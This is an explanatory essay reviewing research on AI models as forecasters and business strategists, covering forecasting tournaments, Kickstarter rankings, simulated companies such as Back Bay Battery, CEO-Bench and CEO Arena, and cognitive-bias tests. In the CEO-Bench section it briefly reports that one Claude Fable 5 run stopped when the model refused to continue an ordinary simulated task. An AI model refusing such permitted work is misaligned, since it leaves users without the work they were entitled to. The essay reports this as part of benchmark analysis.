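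In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question on the site's scoring scale, where zero means the teams did equally well. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), to 0.26 that summer (*p* = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time.

Humans may still have a modest lead over bots. The spring result came from 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The best individual forecasters are still people. When everyone was ranked individually in the summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine of the top ten in spring.

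A team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by 12.08 points. Its size may partly explain this. In the spring, teams of two to ten bots scored about the same, larger teams did worse, and the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. As teams grew, weak bots began to outnumber strong ones, which moved the median forecast towards those of the weak bots.

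Many of these questions resemble ones that businesses ask. The spring set included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. In the parallel Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public, AI agents held five of the top ten places in August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, considers language models close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they could not compete.

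### Thirty projects on Kickstarter

Questions about Tesla or OpenAI come with plenty of news coverage and sometimes a market price, but a new product has neither. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models to predict which of 30 live projects would raise the most on Kickstarter, a website where the public pledges money towards proposed products.

The study used 30 US technology projects that sought at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every prediction between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while fundraising was still open, and placed them in a public archive before the results came in. People and models read the same 500-word summaries, which covered the product, the team and the risks but left out the product's name and the money raised so far.

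Each model read two summaries at a time, wrote an analysis and chose the project it expected to raise more. It compared all 30 projects with one another, seeing each pair in both orders in case the order affected its choice, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of wins determined each project's rank. A group of 346 managers covered the same 870 comparisons between them, with only three per session, so their ranking is collective. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without software.

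The researchers compared each ranking with the final amounts raised, using Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank, and *n* is the number of projects, then, when there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. The last column below shows the typical error in ranking places, found by solving the formula for *d*.

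| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Typical error (places out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% | 6.6 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 9.1 |
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 11.0 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 12.0 |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 12.2 |

The 30 projects form 435 different pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, put about 344 of them in the right order, compared with about 291 for the best investor. (The paper's introduction and discussion give the best human about 60%, but its results section has 67%.)

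The model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (*p* = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (*p* = 0.063). That comparison also somewhat favours the models, because the researchers picked the best of about 20 models but the best of only three investors. The leading GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini was not a lone outlier. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, correlations were lower, but Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest.

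Skill at checkable tasks may not always carry over to forecasting. Across 19 models, scores on a coding benchmark had no significant relationship with accuracy on the Kickstarter forecasts. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, were significantly related to accuracy and accounted for about a third of the variation. Claude models ranked near the bottom in accuracy despite strong results on common benchmarks. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers so few models, but a firm should be wary of choosing a model as an adviser based on its coding scores.

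Judging the forecasts by money raised gives a different result from judging them by rank. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five received nearly all of it. The managers' five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five, about as good as the leading models' picks, while the best investor's five raised only 50% as much. The gap between the managers and the best investor is about $410,000, less than the largest project raised, so missing a single project could explain it.

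Adding human judgement to the best model did not help. When Csaszar and colleagues combined the rankings of Gemini and the best investor, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. A standard formula shows why. If two forecasters have correlations *r*₁ and *r*₂ with the outcome and *r*₁₂ with each other, the correlation of their equal-weight average with the outcome is approximately:

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*r*₁₂)

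Gemini's ranking scored 0.74, the investor's 0.45 and their average 0.67, which implies that the two rankings correlated at about 0.58. The average would have beaten Gemini only if the correlation had been below about 0.29. The best weight for the investor's ranking is therefore close to zero, because it added almost no useful information to the model's. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, but the gain was not statistically significant. Csaszar and colleagues combined finished rankings, so the result does not rule out gains when a person and a model discuss a case before deciding.

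Thirty projects are enough to separate good forecasters from poor ones, but too few to rank the good ones. The outcome was known within weeks and measured pledges, not profit or whether the product was delivered. Backers decide largely from the project's page, so a summary of that page contains much of what determines the result. A launch depends more on how rivals respond and how well the firm carries out its plan. The investors could not meet the founders or look anything up, as they normally would.

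A firm also cannot tell from a ranking alone whether to launch any of its products. If every product's chance of success is below the break-even chance of one third, even a perfect ranking would only identify the least bad product.

### What a launch decision needs beyond a forecast

The firm has to forecast what will happen if it launches. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is preparing a new test. Experts Alexander consulted expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

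Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes even if a Democratic win does no harm, because a weak economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and would also tend to continue into 2027.

Suppose, for example, that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong in 2026, and that the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a bad 2027 is 60% after a weak 2026 and 20% after a strong one. Two thirds of Democratic wins then happen in a weak economy, so the chance of a bad 2027 given a Democratic win is 47% (⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 20%). Given a Republican win, it is 30%. Both forecasts are accurate, but a voter would be wrong to read the 17-point gap as the effect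 of the election result, because the result has no effect on 2027 in this example.

A product launch raises the same problem because firms tend to launch when demand looks strong. A model's forecast of success "if the firm launches" may therefore partly reflect strong demand rather than the effect of launching. The firm needs a causal forecast, which compares launching with holding back under the conditions it faces.

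One way to get closer is to make a separate forecast for each set of conditions. In the example, the gap disappears once weak and strong years are considered separately. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for a model. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but knows of no studies of how well it works. The method can correct only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

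Causal forecasts are hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened under a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times with and without the change. The difference in results is the causal effect, and they can score a model's forecast against it. A game is much simpler than an economy, so a good score would not show that a model can forecast the effects of real policies. The researchers mainly hope to learn how much accuracy drops from ordinary to conditional to causal questions.

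Rare events are another weak point, partly because errors about them barely change the usual scores. Suppose a launch carries a 5% risk of a 60 million loss and a model puts the risk at 1%. The true expected loss is 3 million, but the model's estimate implies 0.6 million, a difference that could easily change the decision. Yet the error worsens the model's expected Brier score by only 0.0016, the square of 0.04. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, but a system could make this kind of mistake on many of them with little effect on its leaderboard position.

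In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. That year, AI did solve one of these mathematical problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. One such miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander writes that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that this is a special problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts from 2022 on questions that resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

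Those forecasts ran for up to three years, much longer than most questions used to test models. ForecastBench includes some long-range questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, but it adds new systems to its main leaderboard after 50 days, so their early scores are based on questions that resolve quickly. A system released in 2026 cannot have a live record on five-year questions until 2031.

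## How well do models choose and carry out a strategy?

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the Kickstarter projects better than any of the investors, and GPT-5 models came close behind. But both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did worse than the average business student at running a simulated battery company. Besides forecasting, a strategist has to decide where to spend money, keep spending it before any results arrive, and make sure the company doesn't run out of cash in the meantime.

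Researchers mostly test these abilities in simulations, where a company can fail hundreds of times without real-world harm and every model starts from the same position. But a simulation needs a rule for what counts as success, and some of the most striking results depend heavily on that rule.

### Eight years at a battery company

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) used Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and supercapacitors, a newer technology, bring in the rest. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a research budget between the two. The budget cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue, which is never enough to fund every project.

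Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old product, and even good management can only limit the decline. Supercapacitor sales can then grow very quickly, but only if the player has paid for several years of research while they earned little. A player who spends too much on supercapacitors too early loses the profits that pay for the research. The player also loses the job, which ends the run, if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, if they stay more than 20% short for over three years, or if the division makes a loss three years in a row.

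Allen and McDonald tested 34 models, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source. In each year of the simulation, a model received the information a student would see and returned 14 numbers and an explanation of its strategy. When the researchers asked six of the models how to win the simulation, Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed descriptions that matched published teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and none of the six could give useful advice about the simulation under its new name.

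The main score combines three results. The researchers rescaled each one so that the worst run in the data counts as 0 and the best as 1, and then took the average:

composite score = (profit + revenue + new-technology revenue) / 3

Profit and revenue are totals for the whole run. New-technology revenue is revenue from supercapacitors in the final year. It is not included in the revenue total and represents the company's future prospects.

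OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the average of 249 MBA students from a leading US university who played the simulation between 2018 and 2025. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the student average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers added in December 2025. Most open-source models did considerably worse than proprietary models.

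The comparison with students is loose. They were taking a course on innovation, which probably led them to expect a new technology to overtake the old one. They also played at home, and some in the later years may have used AI despite instructions not to. Their profits varied widely around an average of $62 million. The standard error that Allen and McDonald report implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so many students probably lost money.

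### Worse strategy or a different goal?

Among the models that scored below the students, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made relatively high profits, but they concentrated on the old technology and so scored badly on the other two measures. GPT-5 at one point paused all research on supercapacitors, giving the long lead times and poor fit with the current market as its reasons.

Two of the three measures reward growth, and their scores had a correlation of 0.76 across the models, so a company that does well on one tends to get credit twice. Suppose a cautious company scores 0.9 for profit, 0.4 for revenue and 0.1 for new-technology revenue, while a balanced company scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the balanced company wins by 0.57 to 0.47. If profit counted for half of the total and the other measures for a quarter each, they would tie at 0.575. With any more weight on profit, the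 cautious company would win.

Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the weights and advise readers to look at the three results separately. Nobody told the students or the models whether to maximise profit, revenue or growth, so a model that pursued profit was not ignoring an instruction.

The weights can't fully explain the results. The frontier models also tended to lose the job earlier, through heavy losses or missed sales forecasts, which is a failure whatever the goal. In an easier version where the player cannot lose the job, GPT-5 and o3 again made high profits but earned little from the new technology, so early dismissal wasn't the whole problem.

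In another test, the researchers told the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still trailed what the lighter models had achieved without the instruction, so misunderstanding the goal evidently does not fully explain their poor results. The instruction hurt o3-mini, the original leader, which overspent on supercapacitors and lost the job much earlier. Overall scores fell, but newer models now tended to do better than older ones, so the apparent decline among newer models depends on leaving the goal open.

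Newer models did not clearly perform worse. The tested versions of o3 and o4-mini both date from 16 April 2025, but o4-mini came second and o3 did worse than the students. Claude Sonnet 4, also among the best performers, is a month newer. The difference between large and lighter models may matter as much as their age.

Whether the cautious models chose badly depends on what the company is worth after the eighth year. Suppose the cautious company has earned $100 million in total and sells $10 million of supercapacitors in its last year, while the balanced company has earned $60 million and sells $50 million. Leaving the old business aside, the balanced company is worth more if a buyer would pay more than one year's revenue for the supercapacitor business. If the owner plans to close the company, the cautious one is better. The composite score gives each measure a third of the weight, regardless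 of what the company is worth after the eighth year.

The results are therefore good evidence that several strong models underinvest in a new business when nobody states the goal, and that these models are poor at keeping their sales forecasts accurate. The results are much weaker evidence that models became worse strategists in 2025.

### Five hundred days at a software company

Researchers at Princeton University built a longer test, CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients, mostly by writing code that queries the company's records. If cash ever falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on the last day.

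Much of what the agent needs to know is hidden. It has to infer what customers will pay, and how satisfied they are, from cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. It pays costs immediately but collects subscription revenue on later billing dates, and research takes days or weeks. Meanwhile, competitors raise customers' expectations and the economy goes through cycles.

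According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, only three of the 14 models in the original results ended their best run with more than $1 million. A fixed rule that used no language model earned $15.76 million and beat all but those three. The researchers have since revised their results to cover 16 models, and the rule now beats all of them.

| Agent | Best run, original results ($ million) | Best run, revised results ($ million) |
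|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.15 | 12.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.8 | 2.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 11.31 |
| Fixed rule | 15.76 | 15.76 |

The researchers don't explain the change. The rule earned the same amount both times, which suggests that the simulated market stayed the same and something about the agents' runs changed. The Decoder notes that one of the original Claude Fable 5 runs stopped when the model refused to continue, and that Claude Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two.

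Chance may also explain much of the change, because each model had only three runs and the table shows only the best one. In the revised results, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.31 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. All three runs used the same starting value for the simulation's random events, so they probably began to diverge because the model made different decisions. A different price in the first month brings in different customers, which changes how much cash is available for the next decision. Over 500 days, such differences can build up until one run succeeds and another goes bankrupt.

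Reporting the best of three runs favours erratic agents. Suppose an agent has a one-in-three chance of finishing with $11 million and otherwise goes bankrupt. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so the reported result will usually be $11 million. But a firm that lets the agent run the company once has a two-in-three chance of going bankrupt.

GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs averaged about $3.8 million, almost four times the starting cash, but two of them ended in bankruptcy. An investor with a hundred small companies might accept that risk, but the owner of a single company probably shouldn't. With only three runs, the true bankruptcy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

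Avoiding bankruptcy did not guarantee a good result. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived all three of their revised runs, but their best results were only $365,000, $75,000 and $44,000. Claude Opus 4.7 behaved similarly when it survived. It repeatedly responded to setbacks by spending less and waiting, which prevented bankruptcy but did not make the company profitable.

### What the better agents did, and why the rule beat them

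Claude Fable 5 kept changing its plan as conditions changed, even late in its best run. In the revised results, 88% of its product development spending went on improvements aimed at particular groups of customers, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all its runs. Competitors in the simulation copy general improvements more readily than targeted ones, so targeting gives a longer-lasting advantage.

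Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also better at finding the most effective advertising channel for each group of customers, and their early forecasts of the company's cash four weeks ahead were more accurate than those of three weak models. Opus 4.8, for example, used past renewals to identify customers who were likely to leave, then estimated the next week's income from that. Both models also wrote down plans for what to do if conditions changed. These comparisons don't establish which habits caused the better results, because they cover only a handful of models and an agent with plenty of customers has more data to forecast from.

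The fixed rule did far less. It kept prices constant, targeted a single group of customers and adjusted capacity to match recent use. It did nothing with market research, large clients or the social network.

But the rule had two advantages over the agents. The researchers tried 24 versions of it in the same simulated market and reported the best. It also put its advertising in the most effective channel from the start, while the agents had to discover which channel that was. The result therefore doesn't show that a manager with a simple rule would beat an AI agent, only that a company could make $15.76 million in this market without reacting to most of what happened there. The agents had to find such a plan on their first attempt, and most didn't.

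The researchers also roughly estimate that a company could in principle finish with about $2.2 billion. Fable 5's best run reached less than 1% of that. To get this figure, they assumed that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices those customers would accept, then cut the total by about half to allow for practical difficulties. Nobody has demonstrated a strategy that comes close.

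Cash on the last day is also an odd measure of a business. GPT-5.6 Sol ran its customer base down to zero by day 420 and still finished with $11.31 million, the second-best result among the models. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers midway through its best run. Winding the company down would score badly in Back Bay Battery, where a third of the score depends on new business in the final year. Running a company as if it ends on the last day may be sensible in CEO-Bench but a poor choice for an owner who wants the company to last.

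The software around a model also made a large difference. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted much less often and earned less when the researchers replaced their own simple set-up with products for programmers, Claude Code for Fable and Codex for Sol. The Decoder describes the same effect in the original tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers suspect that instructions written for software development caused this. A firm that gives a business problem to a coding assistant may therefore get worse decisions than the same model could make with other software.

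### Eight companies in one market

Competitors in CEO-Bench follow a formula. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) instead puts eight companies with identical resources in one market, each run by a different model. Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and operates for 500 days. The models set prices, buy stock, advertise and pay for research, and can revise their policies every seven days. Each model can see public information about its rivals but not their private records.

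The researchers tested one line-up of eight models and eight more line-ups in which a fixed rule replaced one of the models. They ran each line-up three times with different random events, which gave 27 markets and 216 company results. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the company's starting value.

The researchers also compared each model with the rule when either ran the same company against the same seven rivals. For a given model:

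change in the market's total = change in its own company's score + changes in its rivals' scores

The last two columns below show the two parts on the right-hand side.

| Agent | Average score ($ thousand) | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Own gain over the rule ($ thousand) | Combined change for seven rivals ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 0 | 116 | 350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 0 | 132 | −221 |
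| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 0 | 23 | 134 |
| Fixed rule | −47 | 0 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 1 | 14 | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0 | −53 | 109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 3 | −55 | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 3 | −327 | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 9 | −460 | −180 |

GPT-6 Astra has the best average score, but GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms the rule by a wider margin when the rivals are the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranks below the rule but does slightly better than it in the same position. The two comparisons can give different rankings because a company's profit depends on which other companies share its market.

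Sol spent more on marketing and capacity than Astra did, took more customer orders, and cut back when demand weakened. Sol's rivals lost more revenue than they saved by spending less. Astra repeatedly trimmed its stock and unused capacity. Astra's rivals cut their spending by more than they lost in revenue, so they did better than they would have against the rule. Yan and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses because they did not test the causes separately.

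Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 lost money, finishing with a negative score. In all three markets without the rule, the eight companies lost money as a group, so some of the losses may come more from overcrowding than from bad management. The models could not avoid this by staying out, because each began with a company already in the market. A firm considering a product launch can stay out, and in a crowded market, whether to enter may be its most important decision.

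This ranking is more reliable than the one in CEO-Bench, because each model has 24 results. Yan and colleagues also repeated all nine line-ups twice with one of the three sets of random events. The average of those runs gave the same order from first to ninth, although some places changed in individual runs. Astra and Sol made money on average every time, while Qwen's small profit sometimes became a loss. The effects of one model on another were much less stable, and only four of the 56 possible effects were larger than their variation between runs.

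As in CEO-Bench, the researchers had tuned the rule in advance, this time on 75 simulated markets without language models. Those markets had nine companies, while the test markets had eight and the same number of customers, so the tuning may not have suited the test perfectly. The rule was still a stronger opponent than an untrained beginner would be, which makes Astra and Sol's lead more impressive.

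GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three revised CEO-Bench runs but in none of its 24 runs here. The two simulations differ in their markets, starting positions and supporting software, so a bankruptcy rate from one is weak evidence about the other. It would be even weaker evidence about a real company, where a manager can raise new money, sell a division or ask a former colleague for advice. CEO-Bench, for instance, leaves out fundraising, legal compliance and security, and it reduces product quality to a numerical score.

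No line-up contained several copies of one model, but real competitors may well take advice from the same few systems. If they all spent as heavily on marketing as Sol did, their gains might largely cancel out, though we can't tell from these runs whether that would happen.

### The same advice for almost every firm

Most managers who consult a model describe a choice and ask which option is better, rather than letting it run the company. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina examined this kind of advice in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026). They gave seven leading systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, seven either-or choices and ran each choice 50 times per system.

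On most of the choices, the systems leaned the same way. They strongly preferred offering a distinctive product over competing on cost, and using technology to support workers rather than replace them. Nearly all favoured long-term performance over short-term results. They differed only on whether to explore new markets or exploit the existing business, although ChatGPT heavily favoured exploration. The researchers call this tendency towards fashionable ideas "trendslop" and attribute it to training text in which words such as "differentiation" sound attractive and words such as "commoditization" do not.

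They then ran more than 15,000 trials with different ways of asking and another 15,000 or more with different descriptions of the firm. The changes included asking for pros and cons, casting the model as the manager and promising a reward. For two of the choices (a distinctive product or low cost, and supporting workers or replacing them), no change in the prompt reduced the share of favoured answers by as much as 2%. Both sets of trials used only ChatGPT, so they don't establish how the other systems would respond.

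The other five choices moved by an average of 22%, sometimes towards the favoured answer and sometimes away from it. Most of this movement came from the order of the options. Reversing it made the favoured answer 19% less likely, although nothing about the firm had changed. If a manager asks again with the options reversed and the recommendation changes, it was not based on the merits of the case.

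Details about the firm had less effect than the order of the options, changing the share of favoured answers by 11% on average. The descriptions ranged from only naming an industry to describing an organisation in detail, and they covered start-ups, banks, hospitals and charities. If the 11% means percentage points, a recommendation that ChatGPT gave 90 times in 100 without context would still appear about 79 times in 100 with it.

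This small average shift is worrying, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how much the answers should have changed. Perhaps most of these firms should have offered a distinctive product, in which case a good adviser would change the advice for only a few firms and also produce a small average. Large shifts could be just as bad if they occurred in the wrong cases.

Romasanta and colleagues measured the models' preferences but not what happened to firms that followed them. Preferring the same strategy for every firm is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose that 80 firms in 100 would do better with a distinctive product and 20 with low prices. An adviser who always recommends a distinctive product gives the right advice to 80 firms. Another adviser studies each firm and gives the right advice to 75% of each group, or 75 firms in total. The first adviser is right more often but misses all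 20 firms that should compete on price, 15 of which the second identifies.

The researchers point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs, a strategy that the strategy scholar Michael Porter regards as fully legitimate. These examples show that the favoured answer is wrong for some firms, but not how often. The wording may also affect the answers. In the article, the alternative to a distinctive product is "commoditization", described as accepting "price-taker status", which means having no control over prices. Few human managers would find that appealing. The article includes no human answers to the same questions, so we can't tell whether the systems' preferences are more uniform than those of the people they advise.

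A better test would use firms whose results are known. Researchers could describe companies that succeeded or failed with each strategy, change the names as Allen and McDonald did, and check whether the model recommends each strategy more often to the companies that succeeded with it than to those that failed. A model that recommended low prices for the disguised Walmart and a distinctive product for a luxury brand would be using the facts of the case, even if it generally favoured one strategy.

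When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended both options. Romasanta and colleagues regard this as a trap, because a firm that tries to be both cheap and distinctive may end up being neither. Their objection is reasonable for that choice, but it doesn't hold for all seven choices. In Back Bay Battery, the highest scores usually came from protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one. Recommending both was good advice there, if the player got the amounts and timing right.

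*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), which introduces a separate benchmark also called CEO-Bench, lists related faults in models that make decisions for a simulated organisation. The models seek agreement too much, make bold moves without regard to context and contradict their earlier decisions.

Outcomes are even harder to measure in international crises. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with language models in a wargame between the United States and China. The experts received the scenario as a briefing with slides, and the models as a written prompt. Such a study can show where models and experts behave differently, but not whose choices are better, because nobody can observe how each set of choices would turn out in a real war. The models tested also date from early 2024 and are far behind current ones.

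### From advice to action

The advice models give doesn't match what some of them do. When asked about strategy in general terms, nearly every system recommended prioritising the long term, and ChatGPT favoured exploring new markets. But in the Back Bay Battery simulation, GPT-5 protected the existing business and stopped investing in the technology with the best long-term prospects.

The two studies may disagree because one asks a general question about the long term, which mentions no trade-offs, so a model can recommend patience without giving anything up. In the simulation, every dollar for supercapacitors comes out of a small budget, the benefits are years away and a run of losses can get the manager fired. Human managers may well show the same gap between what they say about innovation and what they fund. Differences in product or settings between the two studies may also have contributed,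 even where the model name was the same.

A direct test would be to ask a model to recommend a strategy, let it run the simulated company, and compare its spending with its recommendation. Until someone does this, a firm can't safely assume that a model's general recommendation predicts how the same model would divide a budget.

The mismatch could easily affect the 10 million launch. If a manager asks whether the firm should invest in its future, the answer will probably be yes. But if the same manager pastes in this year's accounts and asks the model to set next year's budget, the model might leave the launch out. Neither answer depends on the launch's chance of success, so the firm would do better to ask separately for that probability and the evidence for it.

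## Which cognitive biases do models share with people?

A firm that asks a model only for the launch's chance of success can still influence the answer by how it asks. If a manager first asks whether the chance is above 60%, the model, like a person, may give a higher estimate than it otherwise would. Researchers have run many of psychology's classic experiments on language models and found that models share some human biases, lack others and sometimes err in the opposite direction.

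### Measuring a bias with two versions of a question

When the correct answer is unknown, a single estimate can't reveal a bias. Researchers therefore ask a question in two versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, and measure how much the answer changes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a marketing manager who must decide how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The second version is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%.

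Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores the shift as:

bias score = *k* × (average option with the detail − average option without it) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's. If a model's average answer is option 5 (40%) without the question about 87% and option 7 (60%) with it, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. Kraishan collected ten answers to each version because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

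The method works only if the added detail is irrelevant. A sensible adviser might take a question about 87% as evidence that large budgets are normal, and could reasonably adjust their answer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) separates the two possibilities by presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Moving towards the number is a bias if it is random, but may be a good use of evidence if the source is reliable.

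### Three large surveys

Malberg and colleagues combined 30 biases with 200 management scenarios and wrote five tests for each combination, 30,000 in all. They gave the tests to 20 models and found every bias in at least some of the models. That standard is easy to meet, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, though later researchers still use its tests.

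*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and analysed more than 2.8 million answers. Depending on the model, between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers matched the biased option. According to the abstract, models with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were less biased in 39.5% of cases, but the introduction gives 39.5% as the largest reduction. More detailed prompts reduced most biases, by up to 14.9%, but increased, by up to 8.8%, the tendency to blame people's character for behaviour that their circumstances may explain.

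These percentages are hard to interpret because they count biased answers instead of measuring how much answers shift between two versions of a question. In one example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive, but a model that guessed would choose the second half the time. In another example, the model chooses between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 on average. Taking the certain 100 counts as biased, although ordinary caution would lead to the same choice.

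*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used paired questions, but tested only three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Planted triggers such as anchors moved their judgements by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points on average. The order of the options had a much larger effect. When the models compared two items, reversing the order changed the choice in 30% to 66% of cases. On multiple-choice opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% by chance.

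### Anchoring and framing

Models most resemble people in anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Kraishan tested seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on five scenarios for each of six biases. The anchoring score averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 places on an 11-option scale, and was positive in every model.

How much an anchor affects a model's estimate seems to depend on what the model already knows. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ignored anchors when asked about a known fact but followed them almost completely when asked about an invented quantity. People's estimates typically move about half as far as the anchor does. Bose points out that following the anchor may be reasonable when it is the only information available. But the launch's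 chance of success is more like an invented quantity than a known fact, so a manager who mentions their own guess of 60% may get a similar figure back.

A framing effect is a change in someone's choice when only the description of the outcomes changes. In one version of an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people imagined receiving $1,000 and then chose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the other, people imagined receiving $2,000 and chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a total of $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people took the certain amount in the first and gambled in the second.

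All seven of Kraishan's models shifted in the opposite direction from people on framing questions, with an average score of −0.336. They were therefore no more consistent than people who show the usual bias, and an auditor who checked only for the human pattern would have missed the problem. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested older models, from 2024 and earlier, on six classic questions about preferences and found that the larger and newer ones answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six questions, and Claude 2 to only one. The studies differ in both questions and models, so it isn't clear whether the direction of the bias has changed over time.

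### Confirmation bias, sunk cost and order

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes. Sunk cost bias is the tendency to continue a project because of what one has already spent on it. If the firm has spent 4 million developing its product, that money is gone whether or not the product launches, so the break-even chance for the remaining 10 million is still one third.

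On written scenarios, models show little sign of either bias. The seven models Kraishan tested leaned slightly in the opposite direction from people on both, although five scenarios per bias were too few to establish this. Bose found no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, whereas past spending makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue.

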